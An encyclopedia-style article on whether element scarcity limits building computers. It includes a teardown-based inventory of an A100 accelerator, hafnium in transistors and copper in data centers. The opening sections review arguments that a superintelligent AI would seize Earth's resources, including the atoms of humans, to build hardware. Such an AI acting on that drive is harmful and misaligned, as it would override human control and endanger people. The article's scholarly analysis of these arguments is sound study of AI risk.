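# Critical minerals and elemental scarcity as limits on turning matter into computers

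## What it means for an element to limit computing

An element limits computing when a shortage of that element, rather than of mass or energy in general, determines how much compute a builder can make. Compute means computing capacity, measured in operations per second or in the hardware that supplies them. Silicon makes up the body of most chips, and copper carries current to and through them. Computers also need smaller amounts of gallium, germanium, indium, tantalum, tungsten and other elements for functions that silicon and copper perform poorly or not at all. Some of these elements are plentiful, while others are rare, are mined only as byproducts of another metal, or are refined in only one country.

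Shortages of the elements used in computers worry manufacturers and governments for commercial and military reasons. They also matter to a well-known argument about advanced AI, in which a highly capable machine turns more and more of the matter around it to its own use, much of it into computers. That argument is usually made about matter in bulk. Whether it holds for actual elements depends on the kind of shortage and on how far a builder can redesign computers to use the elements available.

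### Why an AI system might want more matter

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems of almost any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In the accompanying talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro named the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy that can do work) and matter, because more of each helps with almost any goal. The standard example is a robot whose goal is to win chess games. That goal doesn't include getting money or hardware, but more computing power would help the robot run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concluded that such systems would try to make "every atom" count toward their goals.

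The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including matter, because those means raise the chance of reaching almost any goal. A superintelligence, an agent that reasons about means and ends far better than any human, could turn extra matter into processors to run itself faster or for longer, into backup systems, or into defenses. Bostrom thought such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Even a modest goal might not limit how much matter an agent uses. An agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering material for equipment to keep checking that there were 32, as long as it could do so without sacrificing anything else it valued.

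According to the outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds the premise that an early superintelligence would be able to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. In a much-repeated sentence from his 2008 chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you consist of "atoms which it can use for something else." The sentence omits a condition given in the surrounding passage, that the AI already has molecular nanotechnology and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system.

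Philosophers have disputed whether agents would pursue something just because it is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, that agents would pursue those means, and that agents would pursue them to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments, both informal and mathematical, fail to establish the third claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the instrumental convergence thesis, but says it may not predict much without some knowledge of the agent's final goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.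 These disputes are about motive, and elements would still limit computing even if Omohundro were right about motive, since an agent may want every atom within reach and still be unable to make computers out of most of them.

### The assumption that any matter will do

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall the example with some sympathy in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The example treats matter as fungible, meaning that any kilogram is as useful to a builder as any other. Money is fungible and energy nearly so, but elements are not. If a circuit's design requires a gram of gallium, even a tonne of calcium cannot replace it.

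Bostrom claimed only that matter could serve almost any goal "with mature technology." Agents who lack the technology to turn generic matter into useful infrastructure may often find that gathering more of it is not worthwhile. The strongest candidate for the missing technology is mature nanotechnology, the hypothesized ability to build large products cheaply while placing each atom by design. It would let a builder arrange atoms with enormous freedom but would not turn one element into another, so a machine that places indium atoms would still need a supply of indium. It might, however, cheaply extract scarce atoms from rock that contains little of them, or make good computers from common elements in ways that present factories cannot. Taking apart a human body for hardware, for instance, would be worthwhile only if carbon and the body's other light elements were enough to make a good computer.

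Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave a mathematical version of the argument that does not assume matter is fungible. They modeled an agent in a universe of separate regions, where the actions open to it in a region depend on the resources it brings there, and each action may use up resources or yield new ones. They proved that all of the agent's best plans will interfere even in a region it does not care about, if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to strip the region without a lasting loss of resources, and the resources it gains must be the ones it needs to do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources. The model allows for many kinds of resource and treats technology as a set of actions that convert some kinds into others. A region that has neither the needed element nor anything convertible into it does not meet the theorem's conditions.

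Their worked example, the "Bit Universe", is simpler. Each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and can use one unit to flip a bit elsewhere to the value it prefers. Energy from one region works equally well in any other, so the agent burns essentially all of a region to which it is indifferent, as long as enough bits elsewhere still need flipping. Applying this example to planets assumes that they, too, yield a single resource that is equally useful everywhere.

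One reply is that an AI would mainly be after energy. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* points to the energy in the biosphere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square meter of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square meter holds on the order of 100 million joules of chemical energy. This gives some support to the claim that an indifferent AI might not leave people alone, but less to the idea that it could keep adding computers, because energy only runs the hardware and the AI would still need material to build it.

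### The scarcest input sets the number

Suppose that a computer of fixed design needs a mass a_i of element i, and that a builder has a mass M_i of that element available. The supply of element i is then enough for M_i / a_i computers. Every computer needs all of its elements, so the number N that the builder can finish is the smallest of these ratios:

N = min(M_i / a_i)

The element with the smallest ratio is the binding constraint, meaning that its shortage currently limits how much the builder can make. Economists call this kind of recipe a fixed-proportions production function. Its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another as their relative price changes, is zero.

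A toy computer with three elements and invented figures shows how lopsided the result can be.

| Element | Available mass (M) | Mass per computer (a) | Computers it allows (M / a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 kg | 10 kg | 100,000 |
| B | 60,000 kg | 0.5 kg | 120,000 |
| C | 40 kg | 0.002 kg | 20,000 |

The builder runs out of C after making 20,000 computers, with 800 tonnes of A and 50 tonnes of B left over. C made up less than 0.004 percent of the original stockpile by mass. Another 40 kg of C would double the output, but another million kilograms of A would not increase it. If any material could substitute for any other, the same stockpile would yield almost 101,000 computers at 10.502 kg each, about five times as many.

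Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a system should divide its resources so that a little more given to any part adds the same amount to expected utility. In the toy case, an extra kilogram of C allows 500 more computers, while an extra kilogram of A or B allows none. A rational builder would therefore put its effort into getting C until it has 200 kg, when A also becomes a limit. An agent trying to make every atom count would search for deposits of the limiting element rather than collect matter indiscriminately.

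### Changing the design

The quantities a_i depend on the design, which engineers can change. They can use a different element for the same job in much the same design (element substitution), or change the product or process so that it needs less of an element or none (redesign). Suppose they find that B can replace most of the C in each computer. The new machine needs only 0.0002 kg of C, a tenth of the old amount, but its need for B rises from 0.5 kg to 0.8 kg. The supply of C is now enough for 200,000 computers, and A is still enough for 100,000. B, previously the most plentiful element relative to need, is enough for only 75,000. Output has almost quadrupled, but B is now the binding constraint, so eliminating the remaining C would not increase output further.

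Substitutes often perform worse, and N, the number of machines, does not reflect this. If each new machine performs 80 percent as many operations per second as an old one, the 75,000 new machines supply as much compute as 60,000 old ones, which is still three times what the builder had before.

With several designs available, the builder can compare them. Write a_i(d) for the mass of element i in design d, and c(d) for the compute that one such machine supplies. The most compute that any single design can yield is the largest value, over all designs d, of

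c(d) × min(M_i / a_i(d))

and a second design might use up some of what the best one leaves over. The fungibility premise now has a fairly exact meaning: whatever mixture of elements a builder starts with, some design or combination of designs will turn nearly all of it into compute, at about the same rate per kilogram. That is a strong claim about chemistry and engineering. Reasoning about an agent's goals cannot settle it.

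### Changing the supply

Most figures quoted for M_i depend on prices and machinery as well as geology. The most purely geological figure is crustal abundance, an element's average share of the rock in Earth's crust, given in parts per million or billion by mass. One part per million is one gram per tonne, so a thousand tonnes of average rock contains a kilogram of an element at that abundance. Miners instead look for deposits where natural processes have already concentrated the element.

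The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that can be extracted economically now or potentially later. Reserves are the part of a resource that miners could extract economically at the time of the estimate. Estimates of both change over time. In 1970, the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes, and total copper resources, including undiscovered ones, were estimated at 1.6 billion tonnes. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times the 1970 reserves, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes. Together, the copper mined since 1970 and the 2024 reserves come to 1.69 billion tonnes, more than the 1970 estimate of total resources. The Survey compares reserves to a working inventory, which companies extend as needed. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore doesn't show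 when the metal will run out.

A better separation process raises M_i even if no new ore is found. Suppose the builder's 40 kg of C came from 2,000 tonnes of ore containing 50 grams of C per tonne, or 100 kg in total, and the refinery recovered 40 percent of it. A process that recovers 80 percent would deliver 80 kg, enough for 40,000 computers of the original design. That ore can yield at most 100 kg, enough for 50,000. To get more C, the builder needs more ore or old computers to recycle.

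All of these are stocks, amounts that exist at a given time, but factories depend on flows, the amounts that arrive each year. If M_i is replaced with a yearly supply, the formula gives computers per year. For example, if C arrives at 2 kg a year, the original 40 kg still makes 20,000 computers, but at 1,000 a year for twenty years.

Flow is especially hard to raise for a by-product metal, which refiners recover mainly while producing another metal. They can recover no more of it than the main metal's ore contains, and a high price for the by-product seldom persuades anyone to mine much more of the main metal. In its 2026 work on critical minerals, the International Energy Agency (IEA) gives as examples gallium, which comes mainly from zinc and aluminum production; tellurium, from copper and lead; and germanium, from zinc and coal.

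### Four ways of running short

People call an element scarce in at least four different situations, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

The crust may contain too little of an element. The whole crustal stock divided by a_i, the amount each computer needs, is then less than the number of computers the builder wants. Even with perfect mining, the builder would need a design that uses less of the element or a supply from beyond the crust. This limit matters for a builder who proposes to use up the crust itself, but copper's history since 1970 does not suggest that present industry is near it for that metal.

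More often the element is plentiful but too dilute to recover. The Geological Survey has a separate category, "other occurrences," for material too poor to count even as a resource, and acknowledges that the category's boundary is uncertain. At one part per million, producing a tonne of metal means digging, crushing and treating a million tonnes of rock, even with perfect recovery. The builder then lacks energy and machinery, so cheap power or a much better way of sorting atoms would make some of this rock worth mining.

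Supply may also expand too slowly, even when good deposits exist and the methods for working them are known. By-product metals are prone to this, as is any element that must pass through a series of plants. For the rare earths, a group of metals important for strong magnets, the IEA added up the projects that companies have announced outside the leading producing country. By 2035 the mines could deliver nearly 50,000 tonnes a year, but the refineries could handle under 40,000, and the plants that make metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000. The stage with the least capacity limits output, just as the scarcest element sets N. This kind of shortage lasts until someone builds the missing plants.

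In the remaining situation, the element is available but whoever controls it withholds it. A law may forbid mining what the Geological Survey calls restricted reserves, or a government may limit exports. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest producer of cobalt, introduced export quotas, and the IEA's projected cobalt shortfall widened from just over 15 percent to over 25 percent. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths, which gives its government similar power over buyers.

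Official lists of "critical" minerals reflect this last danger more than rarity. The IEA's measure of criticality combines supply risk, which comes mainly from concentration in a few countries, with the lack of substitutes or other supply routes and the importance of the industries that use the material. A common metal can therefore qualify. The Geological Survey designated copper as critical in 2025, although copper reserves are near a billion tonnes. An element can also be short for more than one reason. Gallium, for example, is a by-product, and one country's refineries produce most of it.

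Bostrom (2014) assumes an agent that can take any resource on Earth, so withholding an element would not stop it. The agent would still have to wait for refineries unless it could build them quickly, and controlling the Earth's crust would not increase the amount of gallium in it.

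## One AI accelerator taken apart, and the hafnium in its transistors

To apply the formula N = min(M_i / a_i), a builder needs the mass of each element in a real machine. Nvidia does not publish a parts list for its AI accelerators, so French, German and Belgian researchers took an A100 apart and dissolved it in acid. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and for about three years it was the most common hardware for training AI models. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) lists the 32 elements that the analysis found. Copper made up 91 percent of the mass, and nearly all of it was in the heatsink, the block of metal that draws heat away from the chip.

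### How the researchers measured it

Cloud companies supplied broken accelerators. The researchers separated the heatsink, the circuit board, the main chip with its memory, and the voltage regulators that feed the chip. They crushed each part, heated it to 500°C for two hours to remove the plastic, and ground what remained to a fine powder. Each acid treatment used four portions of 0.3 grams, so 1.2 grams of powder represented a heatsink of about 1.3 kg. ADEME, the French environment agency, helped pay for the laboratory work and gives a fuller account of it in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

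No single acid dissolves everything, so the laboratory used three mixtures. One was for silver, the second used aqua regia (nitric and hydrochloric acid, which together dissolve gold), and the third contained fluorine to dissolve silicon, tantalum and gallium. The laboratory then fed the solutions into an extremely hot gas, where each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. The brightness of that light shows how much of the element is present.

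These are the results for twelve of the elements, in grams:

| Element | Heatsink | Circuit board | Chip and memory | Voltage regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,300 | 68.7 | 0.08 | 5.99 | 1,374 |
| Iron | 1.58 | 41.7 | 0.002 | 2.20 | 45.5 |
| Tin | 9.20 | 8.50 | 2.17 | 0.40 | 20.3 |
| Silicon | 0 | 9.37 | 3.70 | 0.33 | 13.4 |
| Nickel | 8.55 | 2.05 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 11.1 |
| Aluminum | 1.89 | 4.33 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 6.90 |
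| Chromium | 0.06 | 0.34 | 5.25 | 0.001 | 5.66 |
| Bismuth | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 2.80 |
| Silver | 0.432 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.553 |
| Palladium | 0.049 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.200 |
| Platinum | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.057 |
| Gold | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.043 |

The chip and its memory, the parts that compute, weigh about 13 grams, of which 3.7 grams was measured as silicon. The chips' dimensions provide an independent check on that figure. ADEME measured the main die (the bare piece of silicon that carries the circuits) at 32.4 by 25.8 mm and the six memory chips beside it at 11.5 by 7.5 mm each, for a total of 1,353 square millimeters. At the usual thickness of a silicon wafer, a little under 0.8 mm, that area would weigh about 2.4 grams. The measured 3.7 grams is reasonable, since chip packaging also contains silica.

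Some of the smaller figures are harder to believe. Most of the gold and nearly 90 percent of the platinum turned up in the heatsink sample, where neither has an obvious use. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on the same measurements, associates gold mainly with connections on the circuit board. The heatsink sample was 98 percent copper, with gold and platinum at only 20 to 40 parts per million, and light from that much copper can mask or mimic the faint signal of a trace metal. ADEME warns that one of the two measuring methods does not correct for this interference. It also lists the heatsink and casing as a single sample, so some of the traces may come from the casing. The palladium figure is easier to believe, because three quarters of the palladium was in the circuit board.

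The chromium is also odd, because the chip sample contained 5.25 grams of it but only 0.08 grams of copper, the metal normally used for wiring in a chip package. Steel from the grinding mill could have added chromium, but it would also have added iron, and the sample had almost none.

Falk and colleagues also misstate the amount of beryllium. Their text lists it as the least abundant element, at 0.0000237829 grams, but their table lists 0.0238 grams, a thousand times as much. The digits match, so the figure in the text is almost certainly in kilograms. The amounts for the four components in the table add up to 0.0238 grams, so the least abundant of the 32 elements is cadmium, at 0.0044 grams.

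### One accelerator, and an old one

The table covers only the metal in one finished accelerator model. Falk and colleagues leave out networking, storage, server racks, power supplies and cooling equipment, as well as the much larger quantity of copper in a data center's buildings and power systems. They also leave out metal lost in refining and manufacture. For its own life-cycle calculations, ADEME assumed manufacturing losses of 0, 5 or 30 percent for each metal, depending on the metal's value.

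Newer accelerators are much faster than the A100, which can carry out 312 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training and draws about 400 watts. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 990 trillion and 700 watts for its successor, the H100, and about 2,250 trillion and 1,000 watts for the B200, which joins two dies in one package. Even if a B200 contained twice as much of every element as an A100, it would provide more than three times as much compute per gram.

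It is not clear whether newer accelerators contain more metal. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) studied 174 Nvidia workstation cards from 2013 onward and found that metal depletion per card stayed roughly constant. But their model assigns every card the same metal depletion for its board, casing and heatsink, based on the A100. By their figures, an A100's die and memory add only about 0.1 percent to that amount. The flat trend therefore follows from the assumption and is almost no evidence of how much copper or palladium a newer card contains.

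### The elements that are not in the table

The table doesn't include gallium, germanium, indium, hafnium, tantalum or the rare earths, although lists of the materials behind AI often feature some of them. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, names cobalt, lithium, tantalum and the rare earths as key raw materials for AI hardware. The A100 contained 0.017 grams of cobalt and 0.073 grams of lithium.

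The absence does rule out large amounts. Many circuit boards carry tantalum capacitors, small components that store charge. Even 50 milligrams of tantalum would have made up over 300 parts per million of the board sample, which should have been easy to detect if the acid dissolved it. This board probably had few tantalum capacitors or none.

An element's absence from the table does not rule out thin films of it inside the chip. Hafnium is the clearest case, because chips made with the A100's 7-nanometer process have an insulating layer of hafnium oxide in their transistors. If this layer were a continuous film 2 nanometers thick, the main die would hold about 14 micrograms of hafnium, or roughly one part per million of the chip sample. Dissolving a 0.3-gram portion in 50 milliliters of liquid would give about 6 parts per billion, close to the usual detection limit for this kind of instrument.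 The method could therefore easily miss hafnium, even though it is in all of the chip's billions of transistors. Tungsten is also missing from the table, although chipmakers routinely use it for tiny electrical contacts.

The table can omit elements that are essential to the machine. Like hafnium, germanium is an ingredient of many advanced transistors, but in amounts too small to expect in the table. Gallium and indium matter more in the optical equipment that connects accelerators, which the researchers did not analyze.

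### Ten million accelerators

Ten million A100s would contain 13,740 tonnes of copper and 2 tonnes of palladium. The table below compares these amounts, and those of four other metals, with rough figures for annual world mine production.

| Metal | In ten million A100s | World mine output per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 13,740 t | about 23 million t | 0.06% |
| Tin | 203 t | about 300,000 t | 0.07% |
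| Silver | 5.5 t | about 25,000 t | 0.02% |
| Palladium | 2.0 t | about 190 t | 1% |
| Platinum | 0.57 t | about 170 t | 0.3% |
| Gold | 0.43 t | about 3,300 t | 0.01% |

Palladium is the scarcest of these relative to need, but one percent of output is not much of a limit. Most palladium goes into catalytic converters for cars, and accelerator makers could outbid carmakers for it. If they bought all the palladium produced, they could build about 950 million A100s a year. Electricity would probably become a problem before palladium did, because those A100s would draw around 380 gigawatts, about a tenth of the electricity the world now uses, and the next year's production would need as much again.

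The metal needed for a given amount of computing also depends on how long the hardware lasts and how well its owners use it. Falk and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 1.73 × 10^25 operations. If each A100 lasts a year and achieves 35 percent of its peak speed, training uses up 5,029 of them, which contain about 7 tonnes of copper and 1 kg of palladium. If each lasts three years, the number falls to 1,676. Both counts are based on running accelerators one after another until they fail, but OpenAI reportedly ran about 25,000 at once for about three months, which used up only part of each one's working life.

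Raising utilization from 20 to 60 percent reduces the number of accelerators needed by as much as tripling their lifespan does. Doing both cuts the number by 89 percent, and extending the lifespan to five years would bring the reduction to 93 percent. A worn-out accelerator still contains its metals, including almost all its palladium, so a builder with good recycling would mainly need new metal to expand.

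### Making accelerators from average rock

Anyone turning the Earth's crust into A100s would eventually use up the rich deposits and have to mine ordinary rock, which would change the ranking of the metals.

Geochemists usually estimate that the upper continental crust contains about 28 parts per million of copper and 0.5 parts per billion of palladium. A tonne of this rock holds 28 grams of copper, and an A100 contains 1,374 grams, so the tonne supplies enough for 0.020 of an A100. Since the measured elements in an A100 weigh about 1.5 kg, that is 30 grams of accelerator. The same tonne holds only half a milligram of palladium, enough for 0.0025 of an A100, or under 4 grams. Because palladium is the limiting element, the builder would have to process 400 tonnes of rock for each accelerator, even with perfect recovery. About 43 grams of rock would supply the silicon for one A100.

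The palladium estimate is fairly uncertain because most samples contain so little. Estimates for the whole continental crust, including its deeper layers, are about 27 parts per million of copper and 1.5 parts per billion of palladium. At those concentrations, a tonne of rock yields 11 grams of accelerator, and palladium is still the limiting element.

The heatsink could be made of aluminum instead of copper. Aluminum makes up about 8 percent of the crust, but it conducts heat only about 60 percent as well as copper, so the heatsink would have to be bulkier or the chip would have to produce less heat. Copper use would fall from 1,374 grams to 75. The next table shows how much average upper-crust rock would be needed to supply each metal for one accelerator, before and after the change. The figures after the change are based on the assumption that removing the copper heatsink also removes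 the trace metals measured in it.

| Metal | In a tonne of rock | Rock per A100, copper heatsink | Rock per A100, aluminum heatsink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palladium | 0.5 mg | 400 t | 304 t |
| Platinum | 0.5 mg | 113 t | 13 t |
| Copper | 28 g | 49 t | 2.7 t |
| Gold | 1.5 mg | 28 t | 9 t |
| Tin | 2.1 g | 10 t | 5 t |

Eliminating 95 percent of the copper increases output by only a third, and all of that gain comes from the palladium that the researchers measured in the heatsink sample. If that reading was an error, there is no gain. The grams of accelerator per tonne of rock would fall from just under 4 to about 2, because each accelerator is lighter. For a builder who wants compute, the number of working accelerators is a better measure than their mass.

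Removing the palladium would help much more. Electronics makers use it mainly in capacitors and contact plating. Nickel has already replaced it in most capacitors, and other platings exist. An A100 with an aluminum heatsink and no palladium would need 13 tonnes of average rock, with platinum as the new limit. If the platinum could also be removed, bismuth and gold would become the limits, at about 9 tonnes each.

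Environmental scores that add up the use of different metals can hide a shortage of one of them, because a saving in copper can offset the use of palladium. Falk and colleagues used a depletion score that weights each metal by its scarcity and sums the results, and the heatsink accounted for 80 percent of the A100's total. Switching from copper to an aluminum heatsink would remove most of that total, but the copper saved could not replace palladium if a builder ran out of it.

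Average rock is also a poor guide to present mining. Good palladium ores contain a few grams per tonne, thousands of times the crustal average, while a typical copper ore contains around 0.5 percent copper, less than 200 times the average. With ores like these, the palladium for one A100 takes roughly 100 kg of ore or less, and the copper takes about 275 kg. Palladium would become much harder to obtain than copper only after the deposits were used up.

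### Why transistors contain hafnium

Chipmakers adopted hafnium for its electrical properties, replacing an insulator made of silicon and oxygen, two of the most common elements on Earth. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current through a silicon channel beneath it. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. For decades this insulator was silicon dioxide, which forms easily on silicon.

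How strongly the gate controls the channel depends on the capacitance between them:

C = κε₀A / t

Here A is the gate's area, t is the thickness of the insulator, and ε₀ is a physical constant. The dielectric constant, κ, measures how much the material increases the capacitance. As chipmakers shrank transistors, A fell, and they made the insulator thinner to compensate. By the mid-2000s the silicon dioxide was about 1.2 nanometers thick, or around five atoms.

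At that thickness electrons leak through by quantum tunneling, which lets a particle cross a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. The probability depends on thickness roughly as

exp(−2t√(2mφ) / ħ)

where φ is the height of the energy barrier, m is the electron's effective mass in the insulator, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Because t is in the exponent, small changes matter a great deal. With typical values for silicon dioxide, making the layer 0.2 nanometers thinner increases the leakage about tenfold. Chips were already wasting a good deal of power this way, and another few rounds of thinning would have made the problem unmanageable.

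Hafnium oxide has a dielectric constant of about 20, compared with 3.9 for silicon dioxide. A layer 2 nanometers thick therefore gives the same capacitance as 0.4 nanometers of silicon dioxide, but electrons have to tunnel five times as far. This greatly reduces leakage, even though hafnium oxide's lower energy barrier offsets part of the benefit. Manufacturers normally keep a very thin layer of silicon dioxide underneath because it makes a cleaner boundary with the channel. Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator in late 2007. It also had to replace the silicon gate with a metal one, because silicon gates worked badly with the new material. Other makers of advanced chips followed over the next several years.

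### How much hafnium that takes

A standard silicon wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of 707 square centimeters. A continuous film of hafnium oxide 2 nanometers thick over that area has a volume of 0.00014 cubic centimeters. At about 9.7 grams per cubic centimeter, the film weighs 1.4 milligrams, of which 85 percent, or 1.2 milligrams, is hafnium. The amount in real chips differs somewhat because manufacturers remove the film between the gates and because modern gates wrap around upright fins of silicon, which adds surface area.

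About 60 dies the size of the A100's fit on one wafer. ADEME assumed 0.1 defects per square centimeter, which would leave about 28 of the 60 without a defect. This undercounts the usable dies, because Nvidia sells chips with some faulty sections switched off. At 28 per wafer, ten million accelerators need about 360,000 wafers, whose films together contain a little over 400 grams of hafnium.

Manufacturing uses more hafnium than ends up on the wafer. To grow the film, a machine fills a chamber with a hafnium compound, pumps out what hasn't stuck to the surface, lets in a second gas that supplies oxygen, and repeats the cycle. Some of the hafnium leaves with the pumped gas, and some coats the chamber walls. If only 1 percent reached the wafers, which is probably an underestimate, making ten million accelerators would take about 40 kg of hafnium.

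World production of hafnium metal is about 70 to 100 tonnes a year, so 40 kg is about 0.05 percent of it. The whole chip industry could use a larger share. It processes roughly 100 million 300 mm wafers a year, and if every one received such a film with the same 99 percent waste, the total would be about 12 tonnes. Many of those wafers carry memory or older designs that need no hafnium in their transistors, and a shortage would give manufacturers a reason to capture the hafnium they now pump away.

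Hafnium is a by-product of zirconium refining. Both metals occur in zircon, a mineral common in beach sands, with one part of hafnium to every 35 to 50 parts of zirconium. They are so alike chemically that most users of zircon, such as makers of ceramics, never separate them. The nuclear industry has to, because it makes fuel rod casings from zirconium, and hafnium absorbs the neutrons that keep a reactor running. Refineries that purify zirconium for reactors are therefore the main source of hafnium, and its output follows demand for fuel rods. Most hafnium goes into heat-resistant alloys for jet engines and turbines.

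A chipmaker could easily compete for hafnium. It costs at most a few thousand dollars per kilogram, so even the wasteful 40 kg comes to a few cents per accelerator, although the purified compounds that chip factories buy cost more. Mined zircon also contains far more hafnium than anyone extracts. Mines produce over a million tonnes of zircon a year, containing on the order of 10,000 tonnes of hafnium, and more refineries could separate it if the price justified the expense.

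Hafnium's abundance in the crust is not a limit either. Average crustal rock contains about 5 grams of hafnium per tonne, more than twice as much as tin. Even if 99 percent of the hafnium were wasted, one tonne of rock would hold enough for over a thousand A100s, while the palladium in the same tonne is enough for 1/400 of one.

If separated hafnium ran short, zirconium oxide would be the natural replacement. Its dielectric constant is similar, and memory makers already use it in the capacitors that store data. Engineers originally preferred hafnium oxide for transistors because it was more stable against silicon at the high temperatures of chip manufacture. Many factories now add the insulator after the hottest steps, so this difference matters less, but switching would still mean developing and testing a new process. Zirconium oxide would end the reliance on nuclear refineries, though the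 metal would still come from zircon. A chipmaker could also go back to silicon dioxide and accept larger transistors or more leakage, which would reduce the compute per chip without stopping production.

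## Copper in data centers

Powering and cooling an AI accelerator takes far more copper than the accelerator contains. An A100 has about 1.4 kg of copper, most of it in the heatsink, and draws 400 watts. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that a data center for training AI contains 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, or nearly 16 kg per 400 watts. The amount of copper a data center needs therefore depends mainly on how much power its computers draw and how the building delivers it.

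### Where the copper goes

Copper carries power along most of the route from the grid to the chip. Overhead transmission lines are mostly aluminum, but underground ones often have copper conductors. At the data center, transformers lower the voltage. They are mostly wire coiled around a steel core, and one that can supply about 2 megawatts may contain more than a tonne of copper. The current then passes through switchgear (cabinets of switches and circuit breakers) and an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries run the computers until backup generators start. According to the metals consultancy CRU, these two hold a disproportionate share of the copper outside cables because they contain many busbars, solid bars that carry large currents. More cables and busbars carry the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Thin copper layers in the circuit boards carry it the last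 few centimeters to the chips.

Copper also carries data between servers and removes heat. Many AI data centers now cool their chips with liquid, which flows through copper plates pressed against the chips and then through pipes and heat exchangers. The motors in the pumps and chillers have copper windings. Heavy copper cables connect the metalwork to the ground to prevent electrocution if there is a fault.

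Data center operators install much of the power equipment in duplicate so that a second path can take over at once if the first fails. S&P Global gives a figure of 21 tonnes of copper per megawatt for cryptocurrency mining sites, which can tolerate interruptions, and 47 for Chinese AI data centers, whose operators often duplicate all the power equipment. A builder willing to accept some downtime could save a good deal of copper without substituting another material.

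The division of copper among these uses is less certain. The Copper Development Association's *Copper in Data Centers* (2023), an industry study based on interviews with more than 150 people, gives two breakdowns that are hard to reconcile. One puts 75 percent of the copper in power distribution. The other puts only 8 percent in power systems and 26 percent in networking. The first counts data cables as power distribution, which explains part of the conflict. The racks themselves account for little of the copper. One of Nvidia's 120-kilowatt racks contains just over 300 kg, or about 2.5 tonnes per megawatt.

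### Why builders choose copper

The resistance of a conductor is

R = ρL / A

where L is its length, A is its cross-sectional area, and ρ is the resistivity of the material. A current I produces heat at a rate of I²R. To limit the heat, a builder can use a metal with low resistivity or make the conductor thicker. At room temperature only silver has a lower resistivity than copper, by about 6 percent, and it costs more than a hundred times as much. Copper also conducts heat better than aluminum, which is useful in a cold plate the size of a chip.

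Joints are another reason to use copper rather than aluminum. A data center has a huge number of bolted and clamped connections, and resistance can rise at each one. Aluminum quickly forms a hard, insulating oxide, yields slowly under the pressure of a bolt, and expands more than copper when it warms. A badly made aluminum joint can loosen over many cycles of heating and cooling, which raises its resistance and heats it further. Copper joints tolerate imperfect assembly better, and copper is much easier to solder.

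### Estimates for 2030

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that new data center capacity in 2030 will require up to 512,000 tonnes of copper, or about 2 percent of world use in 2024. The estimate combines the agency's forecast of new capacity with assumptions about the equipment inside. The IEA gives a range for each mineral because there is little detailed data on the chips, cooling systems and other components in different data centers. For gallium, the share could reach 11 percent.

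The IEA expects data center capacity, which was roughly 100 gigawatts in 2024, to double in about five years. That would add around 20 gigawatts a year, so 512,000 tonnes of copper is about 26 tonnes per megawatt of new capacity.

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs for a total of 1.1 million tonnes in 2030 and a range of 27 to 66 tonnes per megawatt. S&P Global's total is higher, at 1.8 million tonnes. Analysts at the bank Macquarie assumed only 4.2 tonnes per megawatt, according to S&P Global's *AI-driven copper boom 'overhyped'* (2024). Fastmarkets' *DeepSeek, data centers and copper demand* reports that they later raised their 2030 forecast to between 330,000 and 420,000 tonnes. The investment site RankiaPro gives a breakdown with the same total, with about 155,000 tonnes for renewable power and the rest inside data centers.

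| Estimate | Copper in 2030 | Tonnes per megawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie | 330,000–420,000 t | 4.2 (in 2024) | Data centers and renewable power for them |
| IEA | up to 512,000 t | about 26 (implied) | Data centers |
| Litowitz and colleagues | 1.1 million t | 27–66 | Data centers |
| S&P Global | 1.8 million t | 39 for AI training | Data centers and a share of the power system |

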